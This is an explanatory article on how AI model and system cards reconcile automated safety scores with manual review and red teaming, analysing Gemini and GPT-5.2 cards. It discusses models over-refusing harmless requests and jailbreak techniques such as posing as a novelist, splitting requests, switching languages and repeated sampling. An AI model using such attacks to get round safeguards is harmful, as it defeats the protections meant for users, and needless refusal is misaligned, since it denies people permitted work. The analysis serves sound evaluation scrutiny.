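# How AI model documentation reports automated and manual safety results that disagree

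## Automated tests, manual review and red teaming, and how their results can disagree

A model card is a short structured document in which a developer describes an AI model, its uses, its limits and its test results. A system card is longer and also covers safeguards, risk assessments and the release decision. Both usually report safety tests, which measure how often the model produces content that the developer's policy forbids and whether it has abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Software scores some of these tests automatically. In others, people read the model's outputs or attack the model by hand. The results can disagree. For example, a card may report that an automated safety score has worsened since the previous model but that human reviewers found nothing serious.

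### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one to two pages. They had in mind simpler models than today's chatbots. Their two sample cards describe a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. A card was to cover the model's details and intended use, the metrics and data used to evaluate it, the results for different groups of people, and any ethical considerations and caveats. The intended readers included machine learning engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions.

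Mitchell and colleagues made two requests that matter for safety testing. Developers should report each type of error separately, so that readers can see how often a classifier raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases, and they should state how uncertain each figure is. The toxicity card also compares version 1 of the classifier with version 5, so model cards have included comparisons with earlier versions since the format was introduced. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they recommended using third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

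System cards came a little later. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) announced a pilot card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta reasoned that a model seldom works alone. The same kind of image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier explains neither product. In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* applied the term to a large language model. OpenAI credited model cards and earlier system cards as inspiration, and it analysed the model along with the usage policies, access controls and abuse monitoring around it.

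The terms "model card" and "system card" have never been used quite consistently. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats the model card as one part of a system card, and lists OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of system cards while Google emphasizes model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has more than fifty entries, the most recent from November 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has eight pages, while the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports major differences in scope, depth and structure. In its sample of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

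The developer writes the card and normally publishes it with the model. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, and that critics considered this a breach of commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Developers also revise cards after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 and six days later added, among other changes, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

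A reader who doubts a figure in a model card can seldom check it against another party's result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test.

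### One prompt through an automated evaluation

In an automated evaluation, software sends a fixed or generated set of prompts to the model and scores the responses. Companies disclose little about their internal pipelines, but Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a comparable one in some detail in *AILuminate*. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops tests for the AI industry. It is based on a written standard that defines 12 categories of hazard and explains what counts as a violation in each. The official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some imitate naive users who ask for harmful content outright, and others imitate users who know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

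Suppose the prompt is a user's request for a crime novel scene in which a bank robber persuades a nervous accomplice to go through with the robbery. The AILuminate standard allows this, because characters in a story may say things that the assistant may not say to the user. The software sends the prompt once, and the model writes the scene. The software then passes the prompt and the output to the grader, a classifier or language model that labels the output as violating or not violating the policy. In AILuminate, the grader is a panel of language models, and MLCommons keeps the panel's exact make-up secret so that nobody can build a system tailored to its judgments.

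Suppose the panel labels the scene as violating because the robber's speech reads like encouragement to commit a crime. A person would probably spot the mistake, but people rate only a small share of the outputs in AILuminate, as a check on the panel. If this output is not in that share, the wrong label is counted in the total with the 11,999 others.

The violation rate is the number of outputs labelled as violating, divided by the total number of outputs. If the grader flags 240 of the 12,000 outputs, the rate is 2.0%. That figure alone means little to most readers, so developers compare it with another rate. If the earlier model had 180 flagged outputs on the same prompts, its rate was 1.5%, and the new model shows a regression of half a percentage point, or a relative increase of one third. AILuminate compares each system with a reference built from the two best-scoring small open models.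 With a reference score of 1.5%, the new model in our example would have a ratio of 1.33 and earn the grade "Good", which covers ratios between 0.5 and 1.5. The top grade requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference score.

Company system cards mostly compare a new model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the fast model gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and scores each by the share of its outputs that are not unsafe, so higher is better. On jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main scored 0.934 and GPT-4o scored 0.937, equivalent to violation rates of 6.6% and 6.3%. Differences can be much larger. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

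Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in such a difference. The prompts are only a sample of what people might type, the model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, and the grader makes errors. From what they had observed, grader error was the largest source. They had deliberately tuned their panel to miss few violations, even if it raised many false alarms, so the violation rates it produces are probably too high. They argue that this has a limited effect on the grades, because the panel inflates the reference score as well.

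That argument holds only if the grader makes each kind of error about equally often on both systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models violate the policy on exactly half of the prompts, and the grader, which the paper calls a judge, classifies about 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The measured violation rates are 46% and 60%, so the second model looks much less safe even though the two are equally safe. These figures imply that, given 100 violating and 100 acceptable outputs from each model, the judge flags 76 violating and 16 acceptable outputs from the first model, or 92 in total, and 90 violating and 30 acceptable outputs from the second, or 120 in total. A judge's errors can also differ between models in practice. The paper cites an earlier study in which two different judges frequently mistook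 a safe behaviour peculiar to the model Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

### Reading outputs and attacking the model

In manual review, people read outputs that already exist, usually the ones that the grader flagged. A reviewer assessing the robbers' scene, for example, sees a prompt that somebody else chose and the model's answer, then decides whether the label is right or how bad the failure is. In human red teaming, people write their own prompts to make the model fail, and adapt to its replies. If the model refuses, a red teamer can pose as a novelist, break the request into harmless-looking parts, switch to another language, or drop the subject and come back to it ten messages later.

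Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for people who build on its models, distinguishes red teaming from two kinds of test that it describes as more structured. Development evaluations run throughout training and measure the model against its launch criteria. Assurance evaluations take place at major milestones, and a group outside the model team runs them on closely guarded data. The guide lists evaluations by independent outside experts as a separate category.

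OpenAI made a similar division for GPT-4. More than 50 experts probed the model, which OpenAI classed as qualitative evaluation. OpenAI also built quantitative evaluations, which gave the model prompts aimed at forbidden categories of content and used classifiers and human analysis to check whether its output contained that content. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged using the term "red team" loosely to include stress testing and boundary testing, and said it was working towards clearer terms, in particular to avoid false assurances.

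The two activities also produce different kinds of findings. Red teaming often provides what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", in which one successful attempt shows that a failure can happen but not how often it will. Finding no failures shows less, because the result depends on who searched, for how long and with what ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 testers leaned towards people with advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this likely influenced how they probed the model.

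Some red-teaming campaigns produce numerical results. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to explore how useful the model would be for planning violent attacks. Each message went to both gpt-5-thinking and the older o3, and the testers did not know which model wrote which reply. They rated gpt-5-thinking as the safer model 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval: 63.7% to 66.5%). This figure measures how often testers judged one model safer than the other under attack, so it can't be added to or subtracted from a violation rate.

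Red teaming also overlaps with automated testing. Software can carry out the attacks. OpenAI reports that Microsoft's red team ran almost a million adversarial conversations with gpt-5-thinking, in addition to the manual work of more than 70 experts. A successful manual attack can also become a fixed test. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra to make sure they no longer work.

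Even so, a reader needs to know which activity a sentence describes. "Experts examined the model and found no serious problems" could refer to manual review or red teaming. If the experts reviewed the 240 flagged outputs, they never saw the other 11,760 and learned nothing about prompts outside the test set. If they were red teamers, they may not have seen any of the 240, and their findings don't show whether the grader was wrong about the robbers. Separate headings help, as in the biological risk section of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which lists expert red teaming and automated evaluations under different headings.

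### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a card reports that the violation rate rose from 1.5% to 2.0% and adds that "expert assessment found no serious concerns." At least four situations would fit this description.

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to sort out these disagreements by treating a test score as an estimate of some underlying quantity. Two scores can be compared meaningfully if the quantities themselves are comparable and each score measures its own quantity accurately. In their medical analogy, readers would dismiss a comparison of the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under the standard one, however many patients took part. Results in model documentation can be mismatched in the same way, but the mismatch is much harder to notice because the different quantities are all called safety.

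The experts may have reread outputs that the grader had labelled and disagreed with the labels. For example, the grader might mark the robbers' scene as a violation while a reviewer applying the same policy marks it as acceptable. In this case the results do contradict each other, and one of the labels must be wrong. If it is the grader's, the scene is a false positive and the violation rate should be lower.

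When an automated grader and human reviewers disagree, the reviewers may be wrong. OpenAI had people check the grader it used to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The policy may also be too vague to show who is right. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for political activities forbidden by OpenAI. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Reading borderline prompts more carefully does not help much until somebody clarifies the policy.

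Automated and manual results can also disagree because they come from different prompts. Suppose the experts never saw the 12,000 outputs and instead spent a week attacking both models in English. They found the new model harder to break, while most of the additional violations in the automated test came from prompts in Hindi. Both results are true, and neither is a correction of the other, because the new model is worse on the automated test's prompts and better on the experts' prompts.

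The results can also disagree in the opposite direction, when a model scores well on automated tests but an attack succeeds. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers than their benchmark records. Microsoft's team reported something like this for gpt-5-thinking, which resisted generic single-message jailbreaks but occasionally failed against tailored attacks over several turns.

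Repeated attempts alone can produce such a gap. A fixed test may put each prompt to the model once, whereas an attacker can keep trying. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published jailbreak study had drawn that many responses per prompt and compared its success rate with that of a rival method given only one. They also tested 160 supposedly harmful prompts, without any jailbreak, on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. The study that supplied the prompts had reported a 31% success rate with one response per prompt. With 50 responses per prompt at a high randomness setting, at least one succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The two experiments used different judges, so the exact difference means little, but the rate was higher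 with more attempts, as the calculation would predict.

The grader and the experts may judge different properties of the same outputs. Suppose the experts read all 240 of the new model's flagged outputs and agree that every one breaks the policy. Nearly all are crude insults, and none would help anyone commit a crime. The earlier model's 180 flagged outputs included five usable sets of instructions for breaking into a house. The new model therefore violates the policy more often but less seriously. A yes-or-no grader cannot show this difference in severity, and Ghosh and colleagues mention a graded scale as a possible improvement to their own benchmark.

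OpenAI gave this type of explanation for one regression in GPT-5, where its researchers judged the outputs to be low-severity violations. Describing failures as real but mild doesn't change the score. The developer is confirming that the regression happened and asking readers to worry about it less.

Finally, the experts may have measured the model against a limit rather than against its predecessor. Suppose the developer allows a launch whenever the violation rate is below 3%. The new model passes comfortably at 2.0%, although its rate is a third higher than its predecessor's. The launch panel's lack of serious concerns is therefore consistent with the regression shown in the table.

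Published model cards fairly often judge results against more than one standard. The Gemini 3 Pro card compares automated scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but reports that child safety results met the required launch thresholds. Its cybersecurity row uses two thresholds. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set and none of 13 in a newer one, which was enough to meet an "alert threshold" but not to reach the critical capability level, Google's term for a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. A rating in words can also combine standards, because a risk can be rated low and still be rated worse than before. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, where it had previously been very low. The change reflected greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

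Unless the developer states which situation applies, readers can't tell whether the automated score still holds. The experts have investigated the regression and explained it away only if they overturned the grader's labels, but many readers will take "no serious concerns" to mean that they did. If the labels were overturned, the developer can publish a corrected rate, preferably after checking the earlier model's flagged outputs the same way. Otherwise the 2.0% still stands, and readers need to know, depending on the situation, which languages and methods the red team tried, how the reviewers rated seriousness, or what the launch limit is and who set it.

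Google DeepMind attributes the regressions in Gemini 3 Pro's automated safety tests overwhelmingly to failures that were either false positives or not egregious, but gives no figure for either group. If almost all of them were false positives, grader errors may explain the regressions, but if almost all were genuine but mild, the model did break the policy more often than its predecessor.

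## How Google's Gemini model cards report safety regressions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has explained safety regressions in this way since at least June 2025. Among its Gemini models, Pro is the most capable, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. At least nine Gemini model cards from June 2025 to September 2026 include a small table comparing the new model's automated content-safety results with an earlier model's, and a sentence on what manual review found.

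### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, in the spring of 2025. The card was six pages long, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called its safety information "meager". Google denied that it had broken any commitments and said a more detailed technical report would follow.

A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse on safety than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it replaced. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the preview, dated 17 April, had a violation rate 4.1 percentage points higher in the text-to-text test, where both prompt and answer are text, and 9.6 points higher in the image-to-text test, where the prompt includes a picture. The card gives these increases as percentages but describes them as absolute changes, so a rise from 10% to 14.1% would appear as +4.1%.

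The finished model did worse than the preview. When Google updated the card for the general release in late June, the text figure was +8.7 points and the image figure +12.9. In the multilingual test, the preview was 0.49 points better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the finished model was 1.55 points worse.

Google DeepMind attributed the regressions partly to the model's training and partly to the automated test. It had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and refuse less, so the model would engage with prompts that earlier models might have refused by mistake. The model's score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Because automated results vary, Google's reviewers also read the flagged content and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. According to the card, the failures occurred in a narrow area,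 explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report of 17 June, gives some support to the first explanation. It compares both Flash models with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. In English text, Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the policy 12.7% less often than Gemini 1.5 Flash but scored 13.2% lower for helpfulness, and Google concluded that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6% higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash for helpfulness and still broke the policy 8.2% less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash was therefore an unusually cautious baseline, and part of the later increase in violations seems to result from removing needless refusals.

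This works less well for images. Gemini 2.0 Flash already had 5.2% more image violations than Gemini 1.5 Flash, even though it refused more. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6.4% more.

Whether Gemini 2.5 Flash's text safety result looks better or worse also depends on which model it is compared with. The June card reports that text violations rose by 8.7 points, while the technical report states that they fell by 8.2%.

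In the technical report, Google added that it had not observed more violations outside the sexual and hateful requests. But one of Google's own tables shows a slightly higher violation rate for the policy on dangerous content, at 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash compared with 25.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results come from automated red teaming, in which Gemini models write the attacks and other Gemini models judge the answers. The 1.7-point difference may be noise, and Google does not give the number of attacks.

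The card rates Gemini 2.5 Flash as similar to Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's separate assurance evaluations. According to the technical report, the 2.5 models had lower violation rates than the 2.0 models for most types of input, but the rate for images was relatively high. Images were a weak point in both the automated and the assurance tests, but the card's paragraph on known safety limitations does not mention them. Google names tone as the main limitation because the model can come across as "preachy", although the tone score had improved by 12.7 points.

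A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) repeated the explanation. It reports separate results with "thinking" (reasoning before answering) on and off. Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, text violations rose by 1.2 points with thinking off and 3.7 with it on, while image violations fell by 0.4 and 5.6 points respectively. Customers control whether thinking is on, and switching it changed the results more than many of the changes between models in later cards.

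### Automated results from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google settled on a table of five automated tests with the Gemini 3 Pro card in November 2025. Three tests measure policy violations in text, in multiple languages and in answers about images. The fourth scores the tone of refusals, and the fifth counts unjustified refusals, meaning refusals of requests the policy allows. Google used the same five tests in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

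The figures below are changes in percentage points. Lower is better except for tone, where higher is better. An asterisk marks a figure the card labels "non-egregious".

| Model and date of card | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2* | +3.1* | +7.9 | +3.7* |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1* | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
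| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10* | +0.11* | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8* |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

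Of the 21 results for policy violations, ten improved, seven got worse and four did not change. Most of the regressions are small. The two largest are the image result for Gemini 3 Pro and the multilingual result for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google DeepMind also lists a card, dated 13 October 2026, for its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. In his newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the card's safety, tone and refusal scores as "number is better". He was more critical of the 217-page safety report that accompanies the 14-page card. He objected that Google compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins.

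To its credit, Google includes the regressions in its tables and prints them in a different colour from the improvements. A note above each table says that the results come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red teaming. Since Gemini 3 Pro, the cards have also reported red-teaming results in a separate paragraph, so readers can at least tell which kind of testing produced each result.

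The model cards have also become easier to read. In the 2025 cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Google explained that a minus sign meant fewer violations. The Gemini 3 Pro card lacks that explanation and describes the scores as an increase or decrease "in performance". Read literally, its −10.4% for text would mean that safety had become much worse, and only the colours and the summary show otherwise. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind labels the colours for improvements and regressions inconsistently, as blue and orange above the table but green and yellow in the footnote. In July 2026, Google DeepMind made the direction clear in the Gemini 3.6 Flash card by printing "Lower is better" or "Higher is better" next to each figure. The column heading in that card also states that the changes are in percentage points.

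### The sentence about manual review

All seven cards use the same two sentences to describe the human review of automated results. Google DeepMind writes that it expects variation in these results and therefore reviews flagged content for egregious or dangerous material. It reports that the review "confirmed losses were overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious".

This is a shortened version of the 2025 explanation. The earlier cards named the kinds of content involved and the usual context, so readers could judge whether a novelist's request for a hateful character was serious. Cards from Gemini 3 Pro onwards omit this information, and their wording is not specific to each model.

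Google also uses the sentence when there is no safety regression to explain. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, none of the three violation rates went up. The only measures that got worse were unjustified refusals in both models and tone in Gemini 3.6 Flash. A refusal or a preachy answer does not seem like a possible false positive in a search for dangerous material.

Google does not define "losses", which could refer to different sets of outputs. In the earlier example, the old model had 180 flagged outputs and the new one had 240. Suppose that 90 prompts produce a flagged answer from both models. The new model then fails on 150 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 90 that the old one failed. "Losses" might mean all 240 flagged outputs, since Google says that it reviews flagged content, or it might mean the 150 new failures. It might also mean the net increase of 60, but reviewers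 can't read a net increase, because no particular 60 outputs make it up. If Google means all flagged outputs, the sentence makes sense even for a model that improved, but then it describes the model's failures in general and doesn't explain a regression.

Other parts of the cards suggest that Google copies text from one to the next. The warning about changes to the tests refers to results "reported below", which was correct in the Gemini 2.5 cards, but later cards put the table above the warning. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, the table compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro, while the footnote on tone names Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash have a similar footnote that names Gemini 3 Flash, two or more versions too early. These slips are small, but they are a reason not to treat the sentence repeated in seven cards as seven detailed findings that happened to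 agree, although Google may well have carried out a new review each time.

The label "(non-egregious)" in the tables is stronger than the sentence it summarises. "Overwhelmingly" allows for a few outputs that were both real violations and egregious, but the label does not, and neither does the note "No egregious losses reported" in the technical report for Gemini 2.5. Google also applied the label inconsistently. In the 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text and image regressions have the label, but the multilingual regression of 1.55 points does not. In the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it appears beside an increase in unjustified refusals, where its meaning is unclear. Google dropped the label starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the +5.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash has no label.

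### What the cards leave out

The most important omission is the violation rate itself. An increase of 5.4 points could be a rise from 2% to 7.4%, which is almost four times as many violations, or from 40% to 45.4%, which is about an eighth more. A developer building a product on the model would treat these two cases very differently.

The image results show the same difficulty. They have not changed in four consecutive cards. The model may break the policy so rarely that it has no room to improve, or it may break it at a steady rate that most people would find too high. Google can publish absolute rates, as it did for automated red teaming in its technical report, but those attacks adapt to the model, so their results are a poor guide to how it performs on a fixed set of prompts.

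Google does not give the number of prompts or a margin of error, although Mitchell and colleagues had asked for a statement of uncertainty. The omission matters because some of the changes are very small. If both models have a violation rate of about 5% and their outputs are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 points with 1,000 prompts and about 0.55 points with 12,000, the number in the AILuminate benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes of +0.10 and +0.11 and its improvement of 0.33 would all be within either margin. The change of 5.4 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash's multilingual result would be unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone if Google used 1,000 prompts, because the margin would then be at most about 4.4 points at any violation rate.

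The Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports a difference on one test that rounds to 0.10 points, which requires at least about 950 outputs from each model if each output counts once and both models answered the same prompts. In a smaller test, a single extra violation would change the rate by more than this difference. Google may have used many more outputs, or may have averaged the scores in a way that makes this estimate wrong.

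The cards also do not report how many outputs people reviewed, how many reviewers there were, or whether the reviewers knew which model had written an output. "Our manual review" could mean two people reading 50 examples or a team reading every flagged output.

Google does not report the split between false positives and mild violations, which could change the result a great deal. Suppose reviewers read all 240 flagged outputs in the same example, from a test of 12,000. If 220 are false positives and 20 are mild violations, the model's violation rate falls from 2.0% to about 0.17%. If 20 are false positives and 220 are mild violations, which would also fit Google's sentence, the rate falls only to about 1.8%.

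Google does not define "egregious" in the cards or say who decides which outputs qualify. Reviewers look for "egregious or dangerous" material, but the reported result covers only egregious material. Unless Google treats the two words as synonyms, the cards contain no result for material that is dangerous but not egregious.

The evaluation approach entry in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, and so on through Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro. These five references end at a general list of evaluation types from November 2025, which doesn't include any of the missing numbers. Google also reports only one result per test in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, although the model has several effort levels, and does not say which level it tested.

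### Summaries and the figures beneath them

Above each table, Google summarizes the results in a sentence or two, and for some models the summary is fair. Google writes that Gemini 3.5 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on safety, and no violation rate in the table went up. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google reports that content safety and multilingual safety improved and that tone declined, which matches the table.

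Google summarizes the Gemini 3 Pro results more generously, again writing that the model "outperforms" on safety although two of the three violation rates rose. The large improvement in text probably justifies the word, but it would mislead someone who mainly wants to use the model with images. Google adds that unjustified refusals remain low, while the table shows them rising by 3.7 points. Refusals could have risen and still be low, but the card doesn't give the actual refusal rate.

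Google's claim that a new model "outperforms" its predecessor across safety and tone is weakest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text and multilingual safety got very slightly worse, image safety got slightly better, and tone improved by 0.02 points. The unweighted average of the three violation results improved by 0.04 points. In the same paragraph, Google more accurately calls the results consistent with the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The red team also found "similar" safety, whereas most of the other cards report "similar or improved" safety.

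In the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, Google DeepMind writes that the model performs similarly to Gemini 3.7 Flash overall, and that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly". The violation rate in those languages rose by 5.4 points, the largest increase in any violation rate in the seven cards. Two months earlier, Google had cited a 5.45-point drop in the multilingual rate as evidence that Gemini 3.6 Flash outperformed its predecessor. The cards for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash also used "outperforms" for improvements of 2.3 to 3.9 points. By the standard Google applied to improvements, "slightly" understates the regression.

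Human red teamers, by contrast, reported similar or improved safety compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash across Google's content policies. They also looked for problems outside these policies, this time comparing the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found "no egregious concerns".

The card does not name the languages in either test. If the red team worked mostly in English, the two results are compatible. If it covered the same languages and found no decline, the grader may have made more mistakes with the new model's answers, or the red team may have tried too few prompts to notice a difference of about five in a hundred. Google gives no explanation specific to this result. After the table, the card repeats the standard sentence about false positives and non-egregious failures that appears in the other cards.

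### Why changes from card to card cannot be added up

Each card compares a model only with the one before it. For images, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.9 points worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash was 2.3 points better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the next four models showed no change. If these changes can be added together, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the image policy 10.6 points more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did. The same calculation for text gives an increase of about 1.1 points.

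Google warns in its cards that the results come from improved evaluations and are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. It refines its graders to reduce both false positives and false negatives, and it updates the prompts. These changes are reasonable, but they mean that two cards may contain results from different tests.

On the test in the August 2026 card, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a text violation rate 1.17 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the test in the September card, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate 0.4 points lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash. Neither card gives the difference between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the September test, so adding 1.17 and −0.4 to compare Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash on that test assumes the difference was the same as in August. If Google had added harder prompts or corrected a common grading error between the two tests, the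 difference might have doubled, disappeared or changed direction.

Two Google documents from June 2025 give different results for the same comparison between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The technical report compares each model with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a reader can subtract one result from the other. If the figures are percentage points, as they are in the cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 4.5 points worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text, 8.9 points worse on multilingual prompts and 1.2 points worse on images. In the updated card, published nine days later, it was 8.7 points worse on text, 1.55 on multilingual prompts and 12.9 on images. The multilingual regression is therefore the largest of the three in the report but the smallest in the card. Google may have changed the tests, and it may also have tested different versions of the model. It says in the report that it had recently updated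 the two text tests, but it doesn't mention a change to the image test, where the two documents differ most.

The warning applies to comparisons between cards. The comparison within each card is still valid if Google reran the earlier model on the new test, which the cards imply but don't quite state.

A series of small regressions could therefore go unnoticed. If the violation rate rose by one point in each of five releases, Google could truthfully describe every model as similar to the one before, and no card would show the five-point increase. Publishing absolute rates would help. Gemini 3.7 Flash would then have one rate in its own card and another in the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the difference would show how much changes to the test had affected the result. Google could also include one older model in every table and rerun it on each new version of the test. It did something similar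 in the technical report, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the baseline for three later models. Since May 2026, its red teamers have also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a fixed comparison for problems outside the content policies, but the cards report that comparison only in words.

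## How OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI report the same kind of conflict

OpenAI publishes safety scores, whereas Google publishes only the changes in them. When a score gets worse, OpenAI usually explains that particular result. Since December 2025 it has attributed regressions to grader errors, requests that its policy allows, chance, and tests that don't match how people use the model. In a few cases it has said it still needs to investigate. Anthropic's cards contain an example of the opposite conflict, in which the score is reassuring but a closer look at the model's behaviour raises concerns.

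### GPT-5.2 Instant and the jailbreak test

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, which comes in a fast version, Instant, and a version that reasons for longer, Thinking. In one automated test, OpenAI inserts requests for forbidden content into known jailbreaks and scores the model's responses with the same graders it uses for its ordinary content tests. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, so the violation rate rose about fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%.

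OpenAI investigated the failures and attributed some of them to the grader. The rest appeared to be a regression on requests for help with illicit activity, and OpenAI promised to investigate it for future updates. It did not say how many failures fell into each group. The published scores show that, for GPT-5.2 Instant to be as safe as its predecessor on this test, about 80% of its failures would have to be false positives, even if every failure of the earlier model was real. If half were false positives, the true failure rate would be 6.1%, two and a half times the earlier figure. Readers can't do this calculation for Gemini models because Google's model cards don't include the starting rate.

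OpenAI measured the 12.2% failure rate after removing the jailbreak prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Removing them raises every model's failure rate, so the 12.2% does not apply to jailbreaks in general. OpenAI also pointed out that GPT-5.2 Instant did better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant, which scored 0.850.

On the ordinary content tests, OpenAI described both GPT-5.2 models as generally on par with or better than their predecessors. That is accurate for Thinking, which improved in ten of 11 categories and tied in the other. Instant improved in five, got worse in five and tied in one. Instant's violation rate for hateful content almost doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%, which OpenAI doesn't mention in the discussion below the table. Its score for illicit requests also fell, from 0.853 to 0.827. This fits the jailbreak result but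 only weakly confirms it, because the same graders scored both tests.

In the section on images, OpenAI says it manually reviewed the failures in the self-harm test, found false positives, and concluded that the model met its safety requirements for launch. The reviewers were checking the model against a launch limit, not explaining a regression, since both GPT-5.2 models had scored higher than their predecessors on this test. OpenAI does not report how many failures they read or how many they overturned.

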